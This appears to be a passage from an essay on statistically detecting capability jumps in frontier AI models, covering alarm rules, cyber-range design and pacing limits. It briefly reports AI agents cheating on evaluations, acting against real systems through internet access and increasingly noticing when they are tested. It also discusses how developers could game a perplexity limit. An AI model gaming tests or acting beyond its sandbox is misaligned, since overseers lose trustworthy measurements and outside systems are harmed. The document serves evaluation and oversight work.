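| Model | $z$ | Calculation | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.3 + 4.8 − 0.5 = 4.6 | 4.6, alarm |

The alarm comes at the fourth model, almost entirely because of that model's own result. Suppose instead that every new model has a $z$ of exactly 1. No single result is remarkable, since about one model in six would score that high by luck. But $S$ grows by 0.5 each time, reaches 4 at the eighth model, and passes it at the ninth.

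The 0.5 in the formula is the allowance $k$, and the 4 is the alarm threshold $h$. A common choice for $k$ is half the lead one most wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a lasting lead of one standard deviation. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed with an average of $\mu$, a standard approximation for the average number of models until an alarm is

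$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \mu - k, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

With $k = 0.5$, this gives the following values.

| Threshold $h$ | Models until a false alarm, if nothing has changed | Models until an alarm, average lead of 1 | Models until an alarm, average lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 119 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 | 4 |

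If a field gets one new frontier result a month, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 28 years, and a threshold of 2 about once in three years. The lower threshold detects a lasting lead of one standard deviation about four months sooner. Defenders who can investigate an alarm with little effort may reasonably prefer the lower threshold. A regulator whose response would cost companies a lot of money probably needs the higher one.

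The trend has to stay fixed because a refit absorbs part of the jump. Suppose ten monthly results lie exactly on a line and the eleventh is 6 points above it. Refitting the line to include the eleventh result tilts it upward, so a twelfth result that is also 6 points above the original line is less than 4 points above the new one. After a confirmed alarm, the index maker should start a new baseline, or every later result will keep the alarm on.

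In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cybersecurity trend and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. These estimates would have brought the test close to an alarm. Dividing each lead by the standard error implied by its interval gives $z$ values of about 2.3 and 2.5, which would have raised $S$ to 3.8. This probably overstates $S$, because the intervals may not include the ordinary scatter of models around the trend. But the next model well above trend would have triggered the alarm, and Epoch reported more such models in July.

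A single faulty result, such as a score on a benchmark whose answers were in the training data, can still trigger an alarm. One safeguard is to cap $z$ at 3. In the invented example, $S$ would then reach only 2.8 at the fourth model, and an alarm would also depend on the next model's result. The cap delays the alarm by at least one release even when the jump is real.

Shared errors are harder to deal with. If a new benchmark is easier than the fit assumed, every model tested on it will appear more capable than it is, and $S$ will climb even if there has been no jump. Several models from one company in the same month can have a similar effect, so entering only the best of them is safer, provided the baseline follows the same rule.

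### Watching many fields at once

An index maker who watches ten fields has ten chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

With six major releases a year, running the same ten tests after each one would produce about three false alarms annually. The same problem arises when someone looks through ten fields after a release and tests only the one that stands out, because picking it out by eye already amounts to ten tests.

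The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Testing each of the ten fields at 0.5% keeps the overall rate just under 5%. A model's score in a field now needs a $z$ of 2.58, instead of 1.64, to count as a jump.

This makes real jumps harder to detect. Suppose a model's true lead in a field is seven and a half months, with a standard error of three months. The test would detect this lead 80% of the time at the 5% level, but only 47% of the time after the correction. The lead would then have to be more than ten months to be detected 80% of the time. Cumulative sums also detect jumps more slowly when they are corrected. To keep false alarms across ten fields as rare as in one, the threshold has to rise from 4 to about 6.3, and a lasting lead of one standard deviation then takes about 13 models to detect instead of 8.

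The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this high by luck) from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.5%, the second with 1%, the third with 1.5%, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values are 0.4%, 0.9% and 1.3%, the method accepts all three, while the Bonferroni correction accepts only the first. This suits a first screening, where missing a jump may be worse than checking a false lead.

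Another option is to screen all ten fields at 5% and then retest any flagged fields on new, independent benchmarks, again at 5%. Both tests flag an unchanged field only 0.25% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm across ten fields is about 2.5%. If the second test is as sensitive as the first, both detect the seven-and-a-half-month lead 64% of the time. The false-alarm and detection rates are both better than with the Bonferroni correction, but this method requires a second set of unsaturated benchmarks in each flagged field.

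Fields are not independent, because a model with higher general ability tends to score higher in all of them. The Bonferroni correction remains valid, but it is stricter than necessary. To look for a jump confined to one field, it helps to subtract the model's lead on a general index that excludes that field before computing $z$. Otherwise, a broad improvement can flag all ten fields at once.

Someone who cares mainly about one field can avoid the correction for multiple tests by naming that field before the release. A team responsible for cyber defence, for example, can test cybersecurity alone at the 5% level and treat any surprises elsewhere as leads to check on the next model.

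## Designing tests that can register a jump

No alarm rule can detect a gain that is missing from the test scores. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results from AISI's hardest cyber range at the time, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The range clearly registered a jump but couldn't measure its size, because a pass-or-fail test can go from 0% to 100% after a gain of six months or a gain of three years.

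### Leaving room at the top

A test can show the size of a jump only if some of its tasks are still too hard for the best model. AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 95 tasks in four tiers, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI reported that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A tier on which every model scores zero can be worth including, since this one later recorded much of a year's progress.

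AISI's two older ranges test longer attacks. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. The table shows results for two versions of Mythos Preview and two other models, with up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones.

| Model and version | Expert tasks | The Last Ones, completed | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, completed |
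|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | about 22 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | 22 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer | – | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

The expert tasks could not show whether GPT-5.5 or the early Mythos Preview was better, because AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than the gap between the models. Cooling Tower was still unsolved when the newer version arrived, so it could show an improvement.

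How much room a test needs depends on how long it takes to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, they double once during the building work alone. For the test to last another year, its hardest tasks must be about

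$$2^{17/4.7} \approx 12$$

times as long as those that models can manage when the work starts. With a budget of 50 million tokens per task, AISI puts the current horizon at roughly 14 hours, so the new tasks would have to occupy an expert for about a month. The longest task in its capture-the-flag suite takes 12 hours.

Test designers can grade difficulty by how long tasks take humans or by expert prediction. Irregular used prediction for FrontierCyber, whose challenges involve real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, so the grades did not predict difficulty for this model. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Its odds of success were about ten times higher than Sol's on Easy challenges but only two to three times higher on Medium and Hard ones.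 The overall total hides this difference. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, so those could still register a further jump. Designers can regrade tasks once several models have tried them, provided they keep the old groups for comparisons with earlier results.

### Partial credit and complete success

On a pass-or-fail count, the early Mythos Preview took the best result on The Last Ones from 0% to 30% in one release. The average number of steps rose much less abruptly, from 16 to 22. One gradual change can explain both, as in the earlier example of a 30-step job. If an attempt ends at the first failed step and each step succeeds with probability $q$, then

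$$P(\text{finish}) = q^{32}, \qquad \text{average steps} = \frac{q\,(1-q^{32})}{1-q}$$

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a per-step success rate $q$ of about 95.3%, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. This halves the failure rate per step and raises the chance of finishing from 21% to 46%. In AISI's tests, both models finished less often than this, perhaps by chance or because the later steps are harder.

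Step counts have a different weakness. A range tests skills in sequence, so a model that gets stuck on one never reaches the rest. The early Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so AISI warned that this failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Starting some runs further along would test the later sections directly. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans something similar for the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

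ExploitBench gives partial credit on a ladder of 16 capabilities. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) lists them in five tiers. The last column below shows the average score of a model that completes that tier and all easier ones on every task.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the model has achieved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Reached the vulnerable code | 13% |
| 4 | 3 | Made the program fail | 31% |
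| 3 | 4 | Gained limited access within a protected area | 56% |
| 2 | 5 | Gained access beyond that area | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | Taken control and run its own code | 100% |

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) found that eight publicly available models routinely reached the vulnerable code and caused a crash, but did not routinely run their own code. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities. A pass-or-fail score would have made the public models look much more alike and much further from success than they were.

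The average can also rank models in the wrong order for practical purposes. A model that completes tiers 5 to 3 on all 41 vulnerabilities but never gets further would score 56% without producing a working exploit. Another model that succeeds completely on 18 vulnerabilities and achieves nothing on the other 23 would score 44%. Only the second model would be useful to an attacker, but it would rank lower. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI uses this kind of average for ExploitBench, which can hide a change at the top of the ladder before the index is calculated.

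*Stopping Is Not the Limit* therefore separately reports the share of runs that reach tier 2 or tier 1. This figure comes from the same runs as the average, so it requires no extra testing. Readers can follow gradual progress in the average and use the top-tier share to track the results that matter most in practice.

### Keeping the conditions equal

A model's score can vary greatly with elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that testers allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that no model tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model in the first table would have had zero completions, and the results would not have shown the jump.

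Raising the token budget can also create a jump, as the rerun of GPT-5.3 Codex showed. At the current frontier, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases AISI's estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. With no change to the models, that is 2.8 doublings, or thirteen months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months.

A small token budget, even when it is the same for every model, penalises newer models more because they make better use of additional tokens. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The longest tasks also need the most tokens, so a low cap removes the tasks that could show a jump. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

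METR (2026) reasonably suggests that a plain score is enough if additional spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. On cyber tasks, testers should run each model at several budgets and publish the whole curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a lower bound.

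The number of attempts can distort a comparison just as badly. If a model succeeds in a single attempt with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 5% success rate has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model with a 20% rate has a 97% chance, so a fourfold difference in reliability looks like less than a twofold difference. Comparing one model's single attempts with another's best of 16 is more misleading, because the same model could score 5% on the first measure and 56% on the second.

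Tools are harder to hold constant over a long series. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber evaluations because attackers have it too. In a few runs, agents used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest evaluations and tightened its controls. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. If earlier models had internet access on a test and later ones don't, the scores may understate the later models' gain. The clean solution is to rerun an older model under the new rules.

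Safeguards also need to be held constant across models. AISI disabled them for Zero Energy, so the result measures what the models can do and is little evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do. Testing an old model with safeguards on and a new one with them off would produce a jump caused by the old model's refusals.

Even under equal conditions, a model may succeed by cheating. In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A higher score may mean that a model has found a new way to cheat, so testers have to read the transcripts of successful runs. They should also read those of failed runs because bugs in a test can stop a capable agent from solving a task, as AISI points out.

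A setup error can change the level of a result without affecting the comparison between models. A misconfiguration gave the models on Zero Energy more access to internal systems than AISI intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failure can still be compared with the Astra models' success, but none of these runs shows whether a model could get in from outside. The range also had automated protection but no human defenders, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

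The tasks also have to stay the same. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. Sol later solved 34 of 226 on the set that Irregular used for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's odds of success on that set were 3.5 times Sol's, but they would have looked almost six times as high if compared with Sol's earlier result.

### How many runs are enough

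The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the early version finished it in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if both versions are equally good. That probability is about 0.37, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. The first completions are not decisive either, since 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.21. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

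To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% level, testers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs of each model. For 60% and 30%, this is 39 runs, or nearly 50 with Fisher's test, which is stricter when samples are small. For 40% and 30%, it is about 350. Ten runs per model are enough only for very large differences, such as the one on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved that range in all 12 runs, so even three failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would have given a p-value of 0.002.

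Fifty runs on a range may be affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 50 would cost about $8,400, probably little compared with five months of staff time to build the range. Time can be a bigger obstacle. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model over four days, from 10 to 13 November. With a median run of 15.4 hours, one copy of the range can fit about six runs in that time, so testers need several copies running in parallel to finish 50.

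More runs on one range only show how well a model does on that range. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time on average across all comparable ranges, but its success rate varies between them with a standard deviation of 30 points. An estimate of that average from ten runs on one range has a standard error of about 32 points, and 100 runs only reduce it to about 30. A single run on each of ten different ranges reduces it to about 14.

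AISI's two ranges illustrate this benefit. The newer Mythos Preview did better on both, with 6 completions against 3 on one range and 3 against 0 on the other. A test that combines the two comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold but much stronger evidence than either result alone.

Testers can save runs by stopping once a result is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that does this automatically. *Knowing When to Stop*, the conference paper behind it, reports saving 57% to 97% of planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. Those trials used tests with 200 items and ten repeats, so stopping early would save far fewer runs on a range with only ten runs in total. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success can be the test's most important result.

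Publishing the margin of error takes no extra work. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave ExploitBench results with 95% intervals, so readers could see which differences between Kimi K3 and other models were larger than the noise.

### Testing successive versions

A model's name isn't enough to identify what someone tested. AISI had two versions of Mythos Preview within weeks of each other, and only the newer one finished Cooling Tower.

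Testers should also record the time and cost of each run, because these can still show progress after the success rate has reached its maximum. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, so the success rate cannot separate them. But the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Cost is also affected by the developer's prices, which can change without any change in the model's ability.

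A practical routine is to test every version on the same small set of hard tasks, rerun the previous version alongside the new one, and label each result with the version and test date. Developers could do the same with training checkpoints to see whether a skill grew gradually between two releases or appeared within a short stretch of training, which nobody can tell from the released models alone.

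Testing many checkpoints creates a risk of picking a lucky one. If five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 30% and get ten attempts, there is a 22% chance that at least one will succeed six or more times and look at least twice as good as it is. Testers should give the best checkpoint a fresh set of runs before announcing an improvement.

### Open problems in mathematics

The writer of an ordinary test usually has to know the answers, which limits how hard the test can be. Unsolved problems, such as the 68 in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, remove that limit. In a fixed-budget run on the set, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none.

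These results are strong evidence that Astra can solve open problems, but weak evidence that it does so more often than the other models. A correct proof of an open problem is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and Astra can't have memorised an answer that nobody had. But comparing 2 of 68 with 0 of 68 gives a p-value of about 0.5, and a model that solved none could still have a success rate of up to 4% on such problems. With more attempts, one of the other models might have solved one too.

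The two proofs would barely change a general index. Under least squares, a benchmark with a score of 3% has about 1% of the weight of an equally steep one with a score of 50%, for the reasons given earlier. If the proofs mark a domain jump in mathematics, a list of solved problems shows it far better than a percentage.

The percentage of open problems solved is a poor summary because nobody knows the highest attainable score. Some problems may be beyond any available method, and others may be badly stated. Designers could add problems that mathematicians solved only after the models' training data ended. The difficulty of these problems is easier to judge because people have solved them, and a model that solves many of them but no open problems would still get a useful score.

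An open problem no longer measures the same thing once someone publishes a solution, because later models may have been trained on it. Models will probably solve the easiest problems first, which makes the remaining set harder. Progress may therefore be speeding up even if the count rises steadily, say by two problems per model. Running all current models on a problem before publishing its solution would make the comparison fairer, and holding some problems back would keep the set useful for longer.

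Checking the proofs takes the most work. Experts can need a long time to refute a wrong proof, unless the model writes it in a formal language that a program can check. Testers also have to search the literature for existing solutions, because finding a forgotten solution is a useful skill but a different one from producing a new proof.

FrontierCyber has some of the same strengths in cybersecurity. Its challenges use current products, and success may require finding a previously unknown weakness. A program can check whether the objective was met, which makes checking easier than in mathematics. But the products' makers fix weaknesses once they learn of them, so here too a task may not be reusable once it has been solved.

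### Looking in fields without tests

All these designs require someone to choose a field first. AISI's work covers cyber, chemistry and biology, among others, but a model could improve sharply at something no one has written a task for. Designers can look for such gains with quick tests across many fields, open-ended trials by experts, and data from actual use.

A broad probe covers many fields but tests each one lightly. Suppose testers write 20 short tasks in each of 100 fields, and earlier models solve 20% in every field. The testers investigate any field in which a new model solves at least nine tasks. If the new model is no better than the earlier ones, this produces about one false alarm per round. If its true success rate in one field has jumped to 50%, the probe detects the jump about 75% of the time. Each round takes 2,000 runs. At a million tokens per run, a round would use less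 than half as many tokens as 50 full-budget runs on The Last Ones.

Short test runs can't detect an ability that needs a long run. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs capped at a million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, although the full evaluation involved 107 tasks with budgets of 50 million tokens. But it also found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict. Short runs may therefore show that a model is better without showing what it can now do. Testers could use some of the compute that short runs save for a few long runs in randomly chosen fields.

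In trials, experts can find abilities that nobody thought to score and that a success rate alone would not show. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious one, which helped them decide what to repair. On Zero Energy, AISI saw models form hypotheses, test them by experiment and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

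Experts differ in skill and enthusiasm, and may credit a new model with something the old one could already do. A better trial gives the same experts both models for equal time, without telling them which is which. The p-value is about 0.02 if nine out of ten prefer the new model, and 0.11 if eight do. Ten experts are enough to notice a large improvement in their own field, but they will overlook improvements outside it.

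Data from actual use can reveal abilities in fields that neither testers nor experts considered. To learn what tasks AI agents perform, AISI has studied 177,000 tools made for them. A sudden increase in tools for an unfamiliar kind of work is a good reason to write a test for that work. The number of tools may also rise because agents have become cheaper or more fashionable, just as the number of recorded software vulnerabilities may rise because companies spend more on looking for them. To check whether ability has improved, testers can give a sample of the new work to an old and a new model with the same budget. Usage data can reveal an ability only after people have found it, and those who want to misuse it have good reason to hide their use.

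## Using the numbers in decisions about release and pace

A developer with a new model has to decide who may use it, what safeguards it needs and how soon to train a successor. A general index can help with the last decision because it shows how fast models are improving overall, but it isn't enough to decide who should have access to a model that writes working exploits, since two models with the same index value can be many months apart in that skill.

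On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for a law on frontier AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop their next frontier models, except for safety work. The law would have to define "much more capable", and a general index is the obvious candidate. If the threshold were 5 points on a scale like the ECI's, the wait would apply to a model about four months of progress better than the last. But the latest AECI interval is almost 11 points wide, so an agency would also need a rule for doubtful cases.

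For now, companies mostly set their pace by judgment. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

In their release decisions, OpenAI and Anthropic tie their strictest safeguards to particular dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model separately in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one rated "Critical" could open new routes. Under the framework's 2025 edition, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September 2026, but the model's level in biology could not be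 inferred from it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that help with new and more destructive weapons. The company uses the AECI only to judge whether AI is speeding up AI development. This makes sense because AI research draws on many skills at once, so a broad measure suits it, whereas a high AECI value can't show whether a model gives usable advice on growing a pathogen.

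A domain index can't show that a model has crossed such a threshold either, because it measures the model's lead over a trend, while the threshold describes what someone could do with the model. The first model to break into well-protected systems could be exactly on trend, and an eight-month lead in a harmless field isn't dangerous. An unexpected lead is still a reason to run the tests that the threshold requires.

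Developers write their own domain thresholds and then judge their own models against them, a weakness that better statistics can't fix. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law, SB 53. He takes this as proof that a company can make one submission for the law and another "for real".

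Under Amodei's outline, AI companies would no longer make these judgments alone. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 already called for mandatory outside tests in four risk areas. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that rules requiring only transparency were no longer enough. So a jump in one domain changed what the company asked of lawmakers, regardless of what the general index would have shown.

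### Training compute as a legal trigger

European law uses a single number, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing the model for large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents. The threshold determines which models come under scrutiny first, but evidence about a model can change the result. The developer can argue that its model poses no large-scale risks, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

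The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when no benchmark score is available. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that a compute trigger may quickly go out of date. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same ability. A model that took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP this year would take about $7 \times 10^{24}$ next year, so an equally dangerous model could fall below a threshold that this year's model exceeded.

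Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. AISI saw this effect when it raised the token budget in its cyber tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to struggle to keep the trigger up to date, and would rather regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models.

Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants to review these criteria every year and eventually replace compute with measures of capability. That would solve the problem of compute thresholds becoming outdated, but a single capability number would still miss a jump in just one domain.

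### A common limit on log-perplexity

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) well enough to continue scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In a November post, he proposed that developers agree on a limit, measured by log-perplexity (how well a base model predicts text) and other means. They would promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour much better.

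Pachocki wants a concrete milestone for crossing the limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers reached the milestone, they could agree on the next limit. Before anyone uses such models, developers should also settle how to evaluate them and how to look for holes in each other's safety arguments.

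OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and propose using it alongside other evaluations. They would judge the first threshold on monitorability, or how well people can still follow what a model is doing. They also say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

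#### The case for it

A developer can measure log-perplexity before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, but a domain threshold protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of and built a test for. Pachocki says developers may not yet be testing for the abilities that will appear next. He also expects ordinary safety tests to become less reliable, because models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them.

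His other reason is speed. He thinks a run of discoveries about pretraining, like the recent run in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. A limit on the result of training applies whether people or AI systems made the discoveries.

It also avoids the problem that compute thresholds go out of date. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking for himself. Tenobrus isn't sure perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing, but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

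The published figures allow a rough check of such a limit. Multiplayer.it's *OpenAI propone dei limiti per l'IA, prima che diventi troppo potente* gives about 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A limit at 0.80 would have held back GPT-6.2 Astra, which later solved AISI's hardest cyber range. But it would have let through GPT-5.6 Sol, which Epoch AI described as a very large leap over the earlier cyber trend. So even a limit chosen with hindsight would have needed a cybersecurity test alongside it.

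#### Objections and replies

The difficulty of comparing laboratories matters more for a limit than for monitoring, because a common limit needs a common measure. For monitoring, Mowshowitz is content at first to follow the trend within each company's models. Measuring in bits per byte would deal with the different tokenisers, and an independent body could hold a secret test text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't currently verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

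Gains made after pretraining are a more serious problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexity, so a limit set just below GPT-4's value in 2023 might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over the next two and a half years. A company at the limit could move its spending to reasoning, tools and longer runs. Pachocki's proposal includes "other measurements", but nobody has said what those would be, and they would have to capture much of the progress that log-perplexity misses.

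A limit would also give developers, who usually want good scores, a reason to make their models look worse at prediction. Suppose a developer altered a model to move 5% of its probability from the likely tokens to random ones. The log-perplexity would rise by about $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$, for example from 0.69 to 0.74, and the developer could reverse the change later. The developer could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and continue on similar text in a later stage. Pachocki concedes that the boundary between training stages can blur.

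Evaluators could catch the cruder tricks by running the model themselves, correcting its probabilities before scoring it, and repeating the measurement after later training. This would require close access to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

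Much of the proposal is still undecided. Reuters observed that Pachocki specified neither the milestone nor who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The later OpenAI essay doesn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it. Agreements between competitors can also raise antitrust problems, which Seul, Kully and Serafino discuss in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

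#### Who supports it

Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing schemes. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft supports OpenAI's openness and has committed his company to sharing its progress on a common test text, but that commitment does not include a limit. Mowshowitz wants every frontier developer to publish its figures, though he doubts that the figures are more than a partial measure of capability.

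Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI. But he wants a law under which a qualified agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds either. Hindustan Times questions whether Anthropic, now a listed company, and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. Others reject pacing as too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes the US congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

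Log-perplexity seems useful to me as an early trigger. An unusually low value would be a good reason to strengthen monitoring before later training begins. If it were the only limit, it would be easy to work around and would give too little information about any one danger.

### One release under two rules

A company that watches only a general index can miss a jump in one domain. In an invented example, its new model scores 170 on the general index, exactly on trend, but 180 on the cybersecurity index, where the trend predicted 170. If the cybersecurity trend rises 15 points a year, the model is eight months ahead of it.

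The company tracks ten fields. Its estimate of a model's lead has a standard error of three months in each field and 2 points on the general index. It considers two rules:

- **Index-only rule:** run fuller tests if the general index is more than 3.3 points above trend, which would happen by luck 5% of the time.
- **Domain-alarm rule:** run fuller tests in any field where the model is more than 7.7 months ahead. With ten fields, this also gives a false alarm on about 5% of releases.

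Under the index-only rule, the company releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. The eight-month lead is just over the domain-alarm rule's threshold, so under that rule the company tests the model's hacking ability before release.

Suppose fuller testing costs $10 million, mostly through delay. If the lead is real and the company misses it, attackers who use the model cause $500 million in damage. For simplicity, assume that fuller testing always finds a real jump and that the company can then prevent the damage.

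| | Index-only rule | Domain-alarm rule |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is real | $500 million in damage | $10 million for testing |
| The lead is a measurement error | No cost | $10 million for testing |

Testing is worthwhile if the chance that the lead is real exceeds 10/500, or 2%. To estimate that chance, the company needs to know how often jumps occur. Suppose 5 releases in 100 have a true eight-month lead in one field and the other 95 are on trend in every field. The next table adds a looser version of the domain-alarm rule, with a threshold of 4.9 months, which gives each field a 5% false alarm rate.

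| Rule | Jumps caught | Jumps missed | False alarms | Damage from misses | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 0.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 | $2,340 million | $48 million |
| Domain alarms, 7.7 months | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | $1,160 million | $46 million |
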